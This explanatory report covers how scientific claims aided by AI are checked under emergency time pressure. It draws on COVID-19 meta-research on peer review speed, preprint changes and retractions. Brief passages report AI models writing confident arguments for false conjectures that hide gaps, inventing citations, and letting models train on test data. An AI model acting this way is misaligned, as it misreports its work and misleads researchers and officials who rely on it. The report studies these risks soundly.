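# Checking AI-assisted scientific claims in an emergency

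## How scientific claims are checked, and what emergencies and AI change

Scientists usually check a new claim in stages, over months or years, before doctors or governments rely on it. In an emergency such as an epidemic, people have to act before those checks are complete. Researchers also now use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce predictions, analyses and whole papers faster than others can check them. An AI-assisted claim is a scientific claim whose prediction, analysis, evidence summary or text came wholly or partly from an AI system.

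Health officials, hospital doctors, editors and journalists have to judge such claims, and few of them can repeat the science themselves. They depend on other people's checks, so they need to know what each check can find.

### The checks on an ordinary claim

Suppose doctors at a hospital review the records of 2,000 patients with severe pneumonia. Of the 500 who were already taking a statin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, 40 died (8%). Of the other 1,500, 240 died (16%). The doctors conclude that statins halve the risk of death.

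A paper's authors are the first to check its claims. They look for patients entered twice, try a different statistical method and ask colleagues to read a draft. They know the data better than anyone else, so they can catch coding errors that an outsider would miss. But they want the result to be true, and they are unlikely to notice an assumption they all share.

They then post the paper as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on a website called a preprint server. The main server for medicine, medRxiv, screens papers in two steps (medRxiv, 2022). Staff check that the paper is a research article, that it gives details of ethical approval, that no patient can be identified and that any clinical trial is registered, while software searches for copied text. Volunteer clinicians then consider whether the paper presents health research with methods and data, and whether posting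 it could harm the public. Screening typically takes two to four days. The screeners don't have to decide whether the finding is right, and medRxiv warns readers that its papers may contain errors. According to *The Story behind the Science*, a history of medRxiv and the older biology server bioRxiv, bioRxiv at first took no clinical research because readers could act on it.

Peer review is assessment by independent specialists, or referees, usually before a journal publishes the paper. A competent referee would quickly see the weak point in the statin study, which is that people on statins already see a doctor regularly and may have reached hospital sooner or been healthier in other ways. Statisticians call such a difference between the groups confounding. But referees usually work from the manuscript and seldom see the patient records, so they can miss errors in the data and will rarely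 recognise invented patients. In biomedicine, publication typically takes 8 to 10 months from submission, according to *An international, cross-sectional survey of preprint attitudes among biomedical researchers*. Other scientists can comment on the preprint in the meantime, but many preprints attract no feedback, according to *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence.

In a reanalysis, other researchers repeat the calculations on the original data. They can find coding errors, misreported numbers and results that depend on one arbitrary choice. Repeating a bad comparison does not correct it, so the statin figures would still be 8% and 16%, with the same confounding. In a replication, researchers repeat the study on new patients. A result that was due to chance tends not to recur, but a second hospital's records may well contain the same confounding and so appear to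 confirm the mistake.

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning patients at random to receive either the statin or a placebo or usual care. With enough patients, the two groups are similar in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a clear difference in deaths is evidence that the drug caused it. A small trial can still miss a modest benefit or a rare harm, and its result may not hold for patients unlike those who took part. Trials are also slow, because researchers have to obtain approval, recruit patients and wait for outcomes.

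Once several studies exist, researchers can write a systematic review. They search for every study of the question, using a method fixed in advance, then judge each study's risk of bias (how likely its design is to have distorted its result) and weigh the findings together. This shows when one result disagrees with the rest. However, the review still misses trials that nobody published, and its combined result can include a fabricated trial that looks sound.

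The last step is correction. A journal can amend a paper or retract it by formally notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. Authors can withdraw a preprint from medRxiv, which then posts the reason and marks every version "Withdrawn" but keeps the original accessible. These corrections happen only after somebody finds the fault, and a retraction does not help patients who have already had the treatment.

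Few claims go through all of these checks, and the order varies.

### Four kinds of AI-assisted claim

Most new biomedical papers now show signs in their wording that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, helped write them. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined about 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They took 379 words that became markedly more common in 2024, such as "delves" and "potential", and used data from 2018 to 2022 to project how often those words would have appeared without AI.

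The estimate rests on a short piece of algebra. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a marker word and *p* the share expected without AI. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the share of AI-assisted papers would have to be at least

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, so at least 25% of abstracts were written with some help from AI. A single word gives a weak minimum, so Holzwarth and her co-authors tried sets of words and kept the set that gave the highest reliable minimum. On simulated papers, the procedure came within two percentage points of the true share.

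The estimates of AI use for full papers were 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025 alone. In passages of equal length, the December estimate was 68% for the Discussion, where authors interpret their results, and 32% for the Methods. In 2025, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries, which suggests that much of this use is translation and language editing.

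The method cannot distinguish text that an AI system lightly edited from text it generated. It also cannot fully separate AI use from people picking up AI vocabulary, although Holzwarth and colleagues think that effect is smaller and slower. It estimates the share of AI-assisted papers in a whole body of papers, but cannot show whether any particular paper is one of them. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), a study of preprint abstracts, warns against using such word counts to screen individuals, partly because they may single out non-native English speakers. Word counts also provide no information about the underlying science. A team that let AI run its entire analysis but wrote the paper by hand would not count towards the 89%, although a team that used AI only to translate one paragraph would.

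*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of weaker work, which is another reason it is a poor warning sign. It is more useful to ask which part of the claim the AI system produced, because different parts strain different checks.

**A model's prediction.** A model trained on past data might rank thousands of existing drugs and put statins at the top for pneumonia, or estimate from a scan which patients will die. Referees can judge how the model was built, but they cannot determine from the paper whether it works on patients outside its training data. That requires replication with new patients and, where the prediction is a treatment, laboratory tests and randomised trials. AI can add candidate treatments in hours, but a trial of each would still take months.

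**An analysis run with AI.** Here a researcher gives the hospital records to an AI system, which writes the code and returns the 8% and the 16%. This weakens both the authors' own checks and reanalysis, because the authors may never have read the code, and they can try fifty versions in an afternoon and report the most striking. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk in using Google's models on open problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. When asked to prove a false conjecture, a model would often produce a confident argument that hid gaps in the reasoning, and models sometimes made small errors such as reversing an inequality. Another expert can find the bad step in a written proof, but the equivalent in a medical analysis may be a decision about which patients to leave out, which the finished paper may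 not show.

Journals can do part of the checking earlier. Staff at *PLOS One* now check Mendelian randomisation studies against set standards before any referee sees them. These studies use inherited genetic differences to estimate the effect of a habit or a drug. According to *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, editorial board members issued the vast majority of rejections before December 2023, but staff were issuing close to 100% by April 2024. A similar screen could suit AI-run analyses that follow a fixed pattern, though it would help less with unusual ones.

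For an **evidence summary**, an AI system reads the literature and reports what it contains. This makes evidence review harder because a reader cannot see which studies the summary left out. The summary may also cite studies that don't exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in all 26 models. A reader can quickly look up a cited study, but finding an omitted one means repeating much of the search.

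An **AI research agent** is a system that carries out several steps of a study by itself, such as planning, coding, analysis and writing. Its papers can be harder to check at every stage, starting with the authors' own review, because there may be no person who knows how the result was produced. openRxiv, which runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, has tried to ensure that there is such a person. *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) requires authors to be verifiable human beings who have contributed to the interpretation and stand behind the work. openRxiv may decline papers with large numbers of fabricated references or a discussion written entirely by AI. Those are signs that the authors did not review the text carefully, but they do not show whether the analysis is right. A wrong analysis can still get through if the agent cites only real papers and a person reworks its discussion.

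### Less time and more claims

Emergencies leave less time to check claims before a decision, while AI increases the number of claims and makes weak ones look more polished. These pressures can occur separately. COVID-19 sped up scientific publishing before chatbots were widely used, and preprint servers would be crowded today even without an outbreak. Both pressures were present when the 2026 Ebola outbreak began.

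The growth in numbers is clearest at arXiv, the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools. arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per author on October 1 but still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Medicine has not reached this point. On October 20 openRxiv reported more AI-assisted submissions but not the deluge that other servers were seeing.

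Researchers who take up AI post more papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers whose abstracts began to show signs of AI with similar researchers whose abstracts did not. Those who adopted AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, a server for social science. The data end in June 2024, before the current generation of models. They do not prove that AI caused the increase, because researchers may be more likely to adopt AI when they are entering a productive period.

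In the same study, more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Publication is only a rough measure of quality, and sophisticated English was always an unfair one. Busy readers did judge papers by their English, but this no longer works because a weak paper can now look finished with AI's help.

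Authors may also do less of their own checking. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes researchers' time more valuable, so they spend less of it refining results that are already good enough to publish. This result is theoretical, and the model assumes that scientific institutions and incentives do not change.

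An example with numbers shows how the pressures combine. Suppose 20 specialists can each spare five hours a week, for a total of 100 hours of checking a week. Suppose also that a thorough check takes eight hours, and that officials ordinarily have ten weeks before a decision but only two in an emergency.

| Situation | Hours available | Claims | Hours per claim | Claims that can get a thorough check |
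|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 50 of 50 |
| Claims double | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 of 100 |
| Emergency | 200 | 50 | 4 | 25 of 50 |
| Emergency, and claims double | 200 | 100 | 2 | 25 of 100 |

In this example, the specialists can still check every claim thoroughly when the number of claims doubles, as long as they have ten weeks, but in an emergency three in four of those claims go without a thorough check.

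When AI polishes carelessly written claims, specialists have less time to check the others. Suppose that 40 of the 100 claims are so carelessly written that a specialist can set each aside in 15 minutes. That takes ten of the 200 hours and leaves 190 for the other 60 claims, or a little over three hours each. If AI has polished the careless claims, specialists can't quickly identify them, and the average falls back to two hours per claim.

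Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, says that the effort needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, has to stay within what the scientific community can manage. Ma argues that the effort needed to produce a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of that effort without making checking comparably easier.

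AI can check papers too. Woodruff and colleagues report that a model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that the first human reviewers had missed. Ma doubts that this will be enough, because automated tools still miss too many serious errors and somebody has to apply them to each paper separately, while one careless author can generate many papers with little effort. On the figures above, specialists could check all 100 claims in a two-week emergency only if AI cut a thorough check from eight hours to two and the shorter check found the same faults.

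## What speed did to checking during COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of science done in a hurry. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) report in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* that scientists released more than 16,000 articles on COVID-19 in the first four months, over 6,000 of them preprints. Other researchers have since compared such papers with ordinary ones, as part of meta-research, the study of how scientists do, report and check research. Most of the papers they examined predate the wide use of chatbots, so the comparisons mainly reflect the effects of urgency rather than AI use.

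In the first months of the pandemic, journals accepted COVID-19 papers much faster than usual. Referees still wrote full reports, but they asked for new data less often, and studies had fewer patients and shorter follow-up. The arithmetic in COVID-19 preprints was no worse than in other preprints. Many preprints never reached a journal.

### Where journals saved time

*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) collected 686 clinical studies of COVID-19 published in journals by May 14, 2020, and matched 539 of them with an article of the same design from the same journal in the previous year. The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 articles and 110 days for the earlier ones. *Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that journals also handled COVID-19 papers faster than papers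 on other subjects in the same months, so they had not sped up equally for all subjects.

The 13-day figure exaggerates the difference, because the slowest papers could not be in the sample. If a journal received a COVID-19 paper on February 1, 2020 and took the usual 110 days, it would have accepted the paper on May 21, a week after the search ended.

*How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and less affected by this problem. It analysed 17 million papers from 2019 to 2022 and traced which preprints later became journal articles. Among those that did, COVID-19 preprints took an average of 142 days to be published, and preprints on other subjects from 2020 to 2022 took 140. This is a different interval, from preprint to publication, but it suggests that COVID-19 papers were not published much faster than other papers during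 the pandemic.

Referee reports are usually confidential, but the medical journal *BMJ* and the biology journal *eLife* publish them, in full or in summary. For *No time for that now!* (2021), Horbach read the reports and editors' letters for 30 papers: ten on COVID-19, ten on other subjects from the same period and ten from a year earlier. The COVID-19 papers averaged 84 days from submission to publication, while both other groups took about 200. Editors accepted all ten COVID-19 papers after one round of review. The other papers averaged 1.6 rounds.

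Referees did about as much work on COVID-19 papers as on others. Each COVID-19 paper had 3.3 referees on average, against 3.45 for the others, and the reports averaged about 2,800 words, against 3,000 and 3,300 in the other two groups. But referees asked for further data or another control experiment less often than they did with ordinary papers, where such requests were common, and they tended to add that the authors need only comply if they could do so quickly. More often they asked the authors to discuss a weakness or tone down a conclusion. *eLife*'s editors told one team that its model perhaps added less to its earlier work than they usually liked to see, but that they would keep the paper because of the epidemic.

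In the statin example from the previous section, a referee with time would ask for a new comparison that accounts for how ill each patient was on arrival. A referee in a hurry might accept a sentence admitting that the two groups could differ, which would tell readers about the problem without correcting for it.

Horbach had only ten accepted COVID-19 papers from two journals. Perlis, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Review in a General Medical Research Journal*, studied 5,013 manuscripts that *JAMA Network Open* sent to referees between January 2019 and June 2021, including those it did not publish. During the pandemic, referees took an average of 13.7 days to return a report on a COVID-19 manuscript and 14.6 days for other manuscripts. Editors rated about 85% of the reports in each group as very good or excellent, although they may have been more lenient in a crisis. Editors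 also found referees more easily for COVID-19 manuscripts, with an average of 44% of the people they invited agreeing to review, compared with 36% for other manuscripts.

Half of the COVID-19 papers in Jung's comparison went through the whole process in about the time this journal took to get a single report. Other journals must have had much faster referees, or editors who decided on fewer reports. Jung and colleagues did not examine the reports, so they could not tell which. When a paper was accepted within a few days, readers have reason to look for the referees' reports, if the journal publishes them, before giving any weight to the words "peer reviewed".

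### How good the early studies were

In *Following the science?*, Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021) examined research papers published from February to May 2020 in four leading journals (*The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*). Pairs of reviewers rated each paper with the standard tool for its design. They judged 33% of the COVID-19 papers to be at low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the other papers. Seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers had already needed a major correction or a retraction, and none of the others had.

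Part of the difference comes from the kind of study. Only 11% of the COVID-19 papers were randomised trials, against 53% of the rest. But a gap remained when Quinn and colleagues compared studies of the same kind. Among observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning treatments, 32% of the COVID-19 papers and 61% of the others were at low risk of bias. Among randomised trials, the figures were 1 of 6 and 46 of 60. The reviewers could see which papers were about COVID-19, which may have influenced some ratings.

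A smaller study shows how much the choice of score matters. Zdravkovic, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, scored 13 COVID-19 articles from four journals and 52 other articles from three of those journals. The COVID-19 articles averaged 12.6 out of 28, and the others averaged 23.7. But the checklist awards points for features such as randomisation and blinding, even when they don't apply to a study. When the team counted only the items that applied to each study, the averages were 72% and 91%, a much smaller but still clear difference.

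Some of the weakness was unavoidable, because in the spring of 2020 a hospital might have seen only a few dozen patients, and nobody could have followed them for a year. The median COVID-19 paper in Quinn's sample had 96 participants and four weeks of follow-up, while the median for the other papers was 815 participants and 52 weeks.

Jung and colleagues published item scores that make it possible to estimate how much this mattered. Each checklist item is worth one point. They scored case series, which describe a group of patients without comparing them with anyone else, out of 5. They scored cohort studies, which follow patients over time and compare those with and without some exposure, out of 8.

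| | COVID-19 articles | Matched earlier articles |
|---|---|---|
| Case series: average score out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Case series with long enough follow-up | 57% | 97% |
| Cohort studies: average score out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Cohort studies with long enough follow-up | 56% | 93% |

Follow-up alone accounts for about 40% of the gap in case series and 30% of the gap in cohort studies. Most of the rest concerns things researchers could have dealt with even in a new epidemic, such as how they chose patients and whether any patients already had the outcome when the study began. Jung and colleagues found that COVID-19 case series and cohort studies scored lower if journals accepted them in under 13 days, but they did not find this for the two other designs they tested. This is weak evidence that speed itself did harm, because journals might also accept simple papers faster.

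Alsawaf, Firwana and colleagues (2025), in *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late*, compared 81 case series and case reports from the first year of the pandemic with 158 later ones on long COVID. They expected the early papers to be worse but found little difference. The only statistically significant gap was in follow-up, which was long enough in 91% of the early papers and all of the later ones. That gap means little, because a study of long COVID by definition has to follow patients for some time.

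Alsawaf and colleagues used the same checklist for case series as Jung and colleagues, who had found adequate follow-up in only 57% of early ones. But the two teams had different samples, and Alsawaf's ratings of the early papers came from six existing reviews, so different people decided how much follow-up was adequate. Scores should be compared only when the same team has rated both groups. Alsawaf's result weakens the case that early case series were unusually poor. It is not evidence about the gap between COVID-19 papers and papers on other diseases, because both groups of papers were about COVID-19.

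Published figures can also contradict one another. For example, Jung and colleagues list 12 of the 53 COVID-19 diagnostic studies they matched as having a low risk of bias, but only 4 of all 63. The two counts cannot both be right if the raters applied one standard throughout.

van Aert, Nuijten and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*, looked for contradictions of this sort in 533 COVID-19 preprints and 533 others, which they matched by server, subject, month and number of authors. Research assistants copied out the statistics, and a program recalculated each one from the other numbers beside it. If a preprint gave "7% (5/100)", the program flagged it. Between 9% and 10% of the statistics were inconsistent, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The team had fixed its methods and hypothesis in advance,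 which makes the negative result more convincing.

Authors in a hurry therefore seem to have checked their numbers about as well as anyone else. Rechecking the numbers takes little effort and is worth doing for any urgent claim, but a pass proves little, since the misleading statin study would pass. A pass may prove even less when AI has run the analysis, because a program that calculates the percentages and fills in the table itself will rarely make a copying error, even if it includes the wrong patients.

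### What changed between preprint and journal article

If peer review catches serious errors, some conclusions should change between the preprint and the journal article. Brierley and colleagues compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with their published versions. A main conclusion had clearly changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. The published conclusion contradicted the preprint in only one of the 184. The most common edits added new findings, and some COVID-19 papers included more patients by the time they were published.

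Three other studies focused on treatment and prevention. Two of them used COVID-NMA, a living review whose team kept adding new studies as they appeared. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, found 139 studies that existed in more than one version by August 2020. An important result had changed in 21% of them, meaning that an estimated effect had moved by at least 10% or a result had gained or lost statistical significance. The abstract's conclusion had changed in 24%.

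Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, used the same living review up to July 2022 but looked only at randomised trials of drugs. Of 109 trials, 81 gave identical figures in the preprint and the journal article for every outcome the team examined. An estimated effect changed slightly in nine trials and changed direction in one. No result gained or lost statistical significance, and no overall conclusion changed.

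For *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021 and searched for journal versions until October 2022. They found 119. Of these, 55% differed from the preprint in some outcome, analysis, result or conclusion, but the changes in the estimated effects were mostly tiny. The conclusion changed in two trials. One went from no benefit to a benefit after the researchers switched statistical methods. The other trial's researchers withdrew their preprint, which had reported a benefit, because of errors in the analysis, and their journal article reported no benefit.

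| Comparison | COVID-19 papers compared | Median days from preprint to article | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 87 of all kinds, to April 2020 | 19 | 17% |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 on treatment or prevention, to August 2020 | 76 | 24% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 drug trials, to July 2022 | 121 | 0% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 trials from 2021 preprints | 186 | 2% |

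The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted changes between versions of the same preprint, and they counted a conclusion as changed if it only became more or less certain. Still, the two later studies cover only randomised trials, whose authors usually fix the main outcome and analysis before they see the results, which leaves less to change afterwards. Someone judging an urgent preprint can reasonably expect a completed trial's conclusion to stay the same in the journal version, but has less reason to expect this of an early observational study.

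The reassuring figure of 0% does not apply to unfinished trials. Davidson and colleagues left out 13 trials whose preprints reported an interim analysis, which is a look at the results before the trial has ended. The journal versions of these preprints had more patients and longer follow-up. In an emergency, officials are most likely to see interim results first.

Small changes between versions could mean that the preprints were sound or that the referees missed their faults. The comparisons can't show which, because none of them independently established how many errors the preprints contained. The risk-of-bias ratings give some indication, as Davidson and colleagues rated only 13 of their 109 trials at low risk, with some concerns about 87 and a high risk in nine. Most trials were therefore published with their numbers largely unchanged and their weaknesses still present. This doesn't mean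 that the referees failed, since nobody can repair a trial's randomisation after the trial has ended. At that stage, a referee can only insist on a more cautious conclusion or advise the editor to reject the paper.

Not every change can be attributed to referees, either. Brierley and colleagues point out that some authors post a preprint only after one journal's referees have commented on it, and that authors also keep revising for their own reasons.

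The paired comparisons also leave out every preprint that never became an article. In Brierley's case this was nearly all of them, as journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints by the end of April 2020. Bai's trials had longer to appear, so they give a better idea of what a reader of a new preprint could expect:

- 117 of the 152 trials (77%) reached a journal with the same conclusion.
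- 2 (1%) reached a journal with a different conclusion.
- 33 (22%) had not reached a journal by October 2022, typically more than 15 months after posting.

Trials with more than 1,000 participants reached a journal at about twice the rate of those with 200 or fewer, and trials at low risk of bias did so at three times the rate of those at high risk. But Davidson and colleagues found that published and unpublished trials had broadly similar characteristics. Their sample excluded vaccine trials, which are often very large, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

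Whitaker and colleagues found that, among preprints from January to July 2020, those on other subjects reached a journal at a rate 76% higher than those on COVID-19. The gap was only 19% over the whole of 2020 to 2022, so the first wave of COVID-19 preprints was the least likely to go through a journal's checks. Journals may have rejected many of these papers, but some authors probably gave up on a paper because events had overtaken it. Either way, the lack of a journal version is a modest warning sign for a preprint that is months old, but not for one that is only a week old.

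### Retractions

In *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics*, Shi, Abritis and colleagues (2022) compared 138 COVID-19 papers with 380 other medical papers. All had appeared since February 2020 and were retracted or withdrawn by May 2022. Of the COVID-19 papers, 82% were retracted or withdrawn within six months, compared with 60% of the others.

The COVID-19 group included 37 preprints, and the other group had none. Authors can usually withdraw a preprint without waiting for a journal to investigate, but this does not explain the whole difference. Even if all 37 preprints were withdrawn within six months, 76 of the remaining 101 papers (75%) must have been too.

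A more serious problem is that the count stopped after 27 months, when most slow retractions had yet to happen. In one specialty, *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of 18 months from publication to retraction, with 31% taking more than three years. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) found 400 retracted COVID-19 papers as of February 2024. Only about 31% of them, some 124 papers, had been retracted within six months, barely more than the 113 such papers that Shi and colleagues had found two years earlier. The two studies used different inclusion rules, but the figures suggest that nearly all the later additions were slow retractions. The 82% figure therefore describes only the faults that people found early. Papers on other subjects will have had late retractions too, so the COVID-19 papers may still have been retracted faster on average.

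How quickly papers are retracted is also a separate question from how often they are retracted. Shi and colleagues counted retracted papers without dividing by the number published, so their study gives no rate. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, calculated rates from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. For papers from 2020 to 2022, the rate for COVID-19 was not especially high, and was lower than the rates for tuberculosis, hepatitis C and influenza. However, an earlier study that Whitaker and colleagues cite found a higher withdrawal rate for COVID-19 papers (0.26%) than for influenza papers (0.023%).

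The number of retracted COVID-19 papers depends on the database searched. Furuse found 40 in PubMed, which leaves out some preprints. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* found ten times as many in the specialist Retraction Watch database. Furuse warns that the counts for recent years are too low because investigations take time. Whitaker and colleagues identified about 508,000 COVID-19 papers by their titles. Out of that total, 40 retractions would be about 1 in every 10,000 papers, and 400 would be about 8 in every 10,000. These rates are rough because each number comes from a different database, but they show that any single retraction rate can't be relied on heavily.

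The reasons for retraction are also unclear. In Shi's sample, 61% of the COVID-19 notices gave no specific reason or cited some concern other than misconduct, compared with 33% of the others. None of the COVID-19 notices gave fabrication or falsification as the main reason, even though journals had retracted two prominent COVID-19 papers in 2020 because nobody could verify the patient data from the company Surgisphere.

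Even a complete count of retractions would depend on both how many papers were wrong and how hard people looked for errors. Suppose that two fields each publish 10,000 papers, and that 100 papers in each field are seriously wrong. If readers' checks lead to 30 retractions in one field and 5 in the other, the first has six times the retraction rate even though both have the same number of faulty papers.

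COVID-19 papers had more readers than other papers. By the end of April 2020, the COVID-19 articles in Zdravkovic's sample had a median of 45 citations, compared with 2 for the other articles. Horbach found that COVID-19 papers in the *BMJ* drew roughly ten times as many published responses within two months as earlier papers had in a year, although the responses were less critical of the methods. More attention should lead to more retractions, and faster ones.

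Retraction rates are therefore a poor guide to the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. They are an even worse guide for AI-assisted claims. If AI doubles the number of papers while the number of people looking for faults stays the same, journals could retract a smaller share of papers even as a larger share are wrong.

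## Deciding how much checking a claim needs before anyone acts

In the earlier example of 100 claims and a two-week deadline, specialists could thoroughly check only 25, so somebody has to decide which to check first. A polished paper is no longer a sign of careful work, so when deciding, it is better to start with what would happen to people if officials acted on a false claim or delayed acting on a true one.

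### Four questions about an urgent claim

The first step is to write down the proposed action, because one claim can support several. If a preprint reports that statins halve deaths from pneumonia, a hospital might start a trial, a government might buy up supplies, or doctors might give statins to every patient. Starting a trial requires much less confidence in the claim than treating everyone does. Once the action is clear, there are four things to ask:

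1. How much harm would the action do if the claim is false?
2. How much harm would a delay do if the claim is true?
3. How easily could officials undo the action?
4. How often do claims of this kind turn out to be true?

A false claim that a drug works can cause side effects, shortages for people who already depend on the drug, and trials that never recruit enough patients. A false warning can also do harm. In 2020 the World Health Organization temporarily halted its hydroxychloroquine trials after one of the Surgisphere papers, since retracted, linked the drug to heart problems, as Inside Higher Ed reported.

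Estimates of the harm of delay usually come from a model, so they need checking too. Stegenga (2023) argues in *Fast Science* that a large, imminent and plausible threat can justify acting on science that breaks some of the usual rules. But the case for the remedy should not rest on the same doubtful assumptions as the estimate of the threat. If one AI model both forecasts the deaths and predicts that a drug would prevent them, a single error could inflate both figures.

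Officials can withdraw advice in a day, but nobody can undo a dose already given, and doctors may keep using a treatment they have got used to. Reversing an action also requires someone to be collecting the information that would show it was time to stop.

The answers to the first three questions give a rough sorting:

| Harm if the claim is false | Harm of delay if it is true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
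| Small and easy to undo | Large | Look for obvious errors, act, and keep checking |
| Large or hard to undo | Large | Do the checks that take hours or days, then use the treatment within a randomised trial |
| Large or hard to undo | Small | Wait for the full checks |
| Small and easy to undo | Small | Leave the claim in the ordinary queue |

The fourth question matters most in the second row, where both mistakes are expensive. If acting on a true claim would save *B* lives and acting on a false one would cost *H* lives, then acting saves lives on average only if the chance that the claim is true is above

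*H* / (*B* + *H*).

Nobody will know these numbers exactly, so it helps to try a low and a high guess for each. If the decision is the same either way, a better estimate isn't needed. If changing one number changes the decision, that is the number to check first.

### Why most positive results can be false

Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate drugs for a new disease and 10 of them work. A computational screen passes 80% of the drugs that work (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of those that don't (its specificity), so it passes 8 working drugs and 99 useless ones. A second, independent check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

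| | Drugs that work | Drugs that don't | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Passed the screen | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Passed both checks | 6.4 | 5.0 | 56% |

Although the screen sounds accurate, more than nine in ten of the drugs that pass it don't work, because only 1% of the drugs tested do. If 10% of the drugs tested worked, 47% of those that passed would work.

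The second check helps this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If 20 of the 99 useless drugs had a flaw that let them pass both checks, the final share would fall from 56% to 21%. This could easily happen if the same AI model produced the prediction and then reviewed it, or if both checks used the same faulty data.

For AI-assisted claims, the base rate is often unknown. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that nobody can test a new hypothesis at the moment an AI system proposes it, so a person or a language model rates how novel and plausible it seems. Those ratings don't show how often such hypotheses turn out to be true. Audits could, but they are still tiny. *When AI Does Science* (2025) examined three radiation biology hypotheses from an AI research agent called KOSMOS and reported failures in two, including one where the data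 were indistinguishable from noise, but three hypotheses are too few to give a rate.

The specificity may also be uncertain. According to *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the usual 0.05 threshold will produce about 100 positive results by chance even if every hypothesis is false. Statistical corrections can account for this if the system reports every test. But AI-written code may also let a model train on its test data, which inflates the results in a way that no statistical correction can fix.

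Now suppose AI supplies ten times as many candidates, but the laboratory doing the second check can still test only 107 drugs and picks them at random from those that passed the screen. The result depends on how good the extra candidates are.

| | 1,000 candidates, 10 work | 10,000 candidates, 100 work | 10,000 candidates, 20 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screen | 107 | 1,070 | 1,014 |
| Tested in the laboratory | 107 | 107 | 107 |
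| Working drugs confirmed | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Useless drugs that also passed | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Share of confirmed drugs that work | 56% | 56% | 20% |
| Working drugs left untested | 0 | 72 | 14 |

If the extra candidates are as good as the originals, the laboratory finds no more working drugs than before. If they are worse, it finds fewer, because useless candidates take up most of its time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that the backlog moves to the laboratory because ideas are becoming nearly free while physical tests are not. Mathematics is an exception. *NOVA* (2026) explains that a computer can check a formal proof almost perfectly, while laboratory tests let some false results through and some hypotheses would take years to test.

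More candidates help if the screen also improves. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies AI systems that propose solutions to research problems. If a screen rejects more invalid solutions while keeping the same share of valid ones, experts have fewer to review for each valid one they find. In the example with 100 working drugs, the screen would need a specificity of 99.7% to pass 80 working drugs and only 27 useless ones. The laboratory could then test all 107 and confirm 64 working drugs, ten times as many as before.

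### When a trial is worth the wait

A trial delays the benefit of a treatment that works, so it is justified only if the benefit of running it outweighs the harm of the delay. Suppose that 10,000 patients a month could receive a new treatment that would either save 200 lives a month or cause 50 deaths a month.

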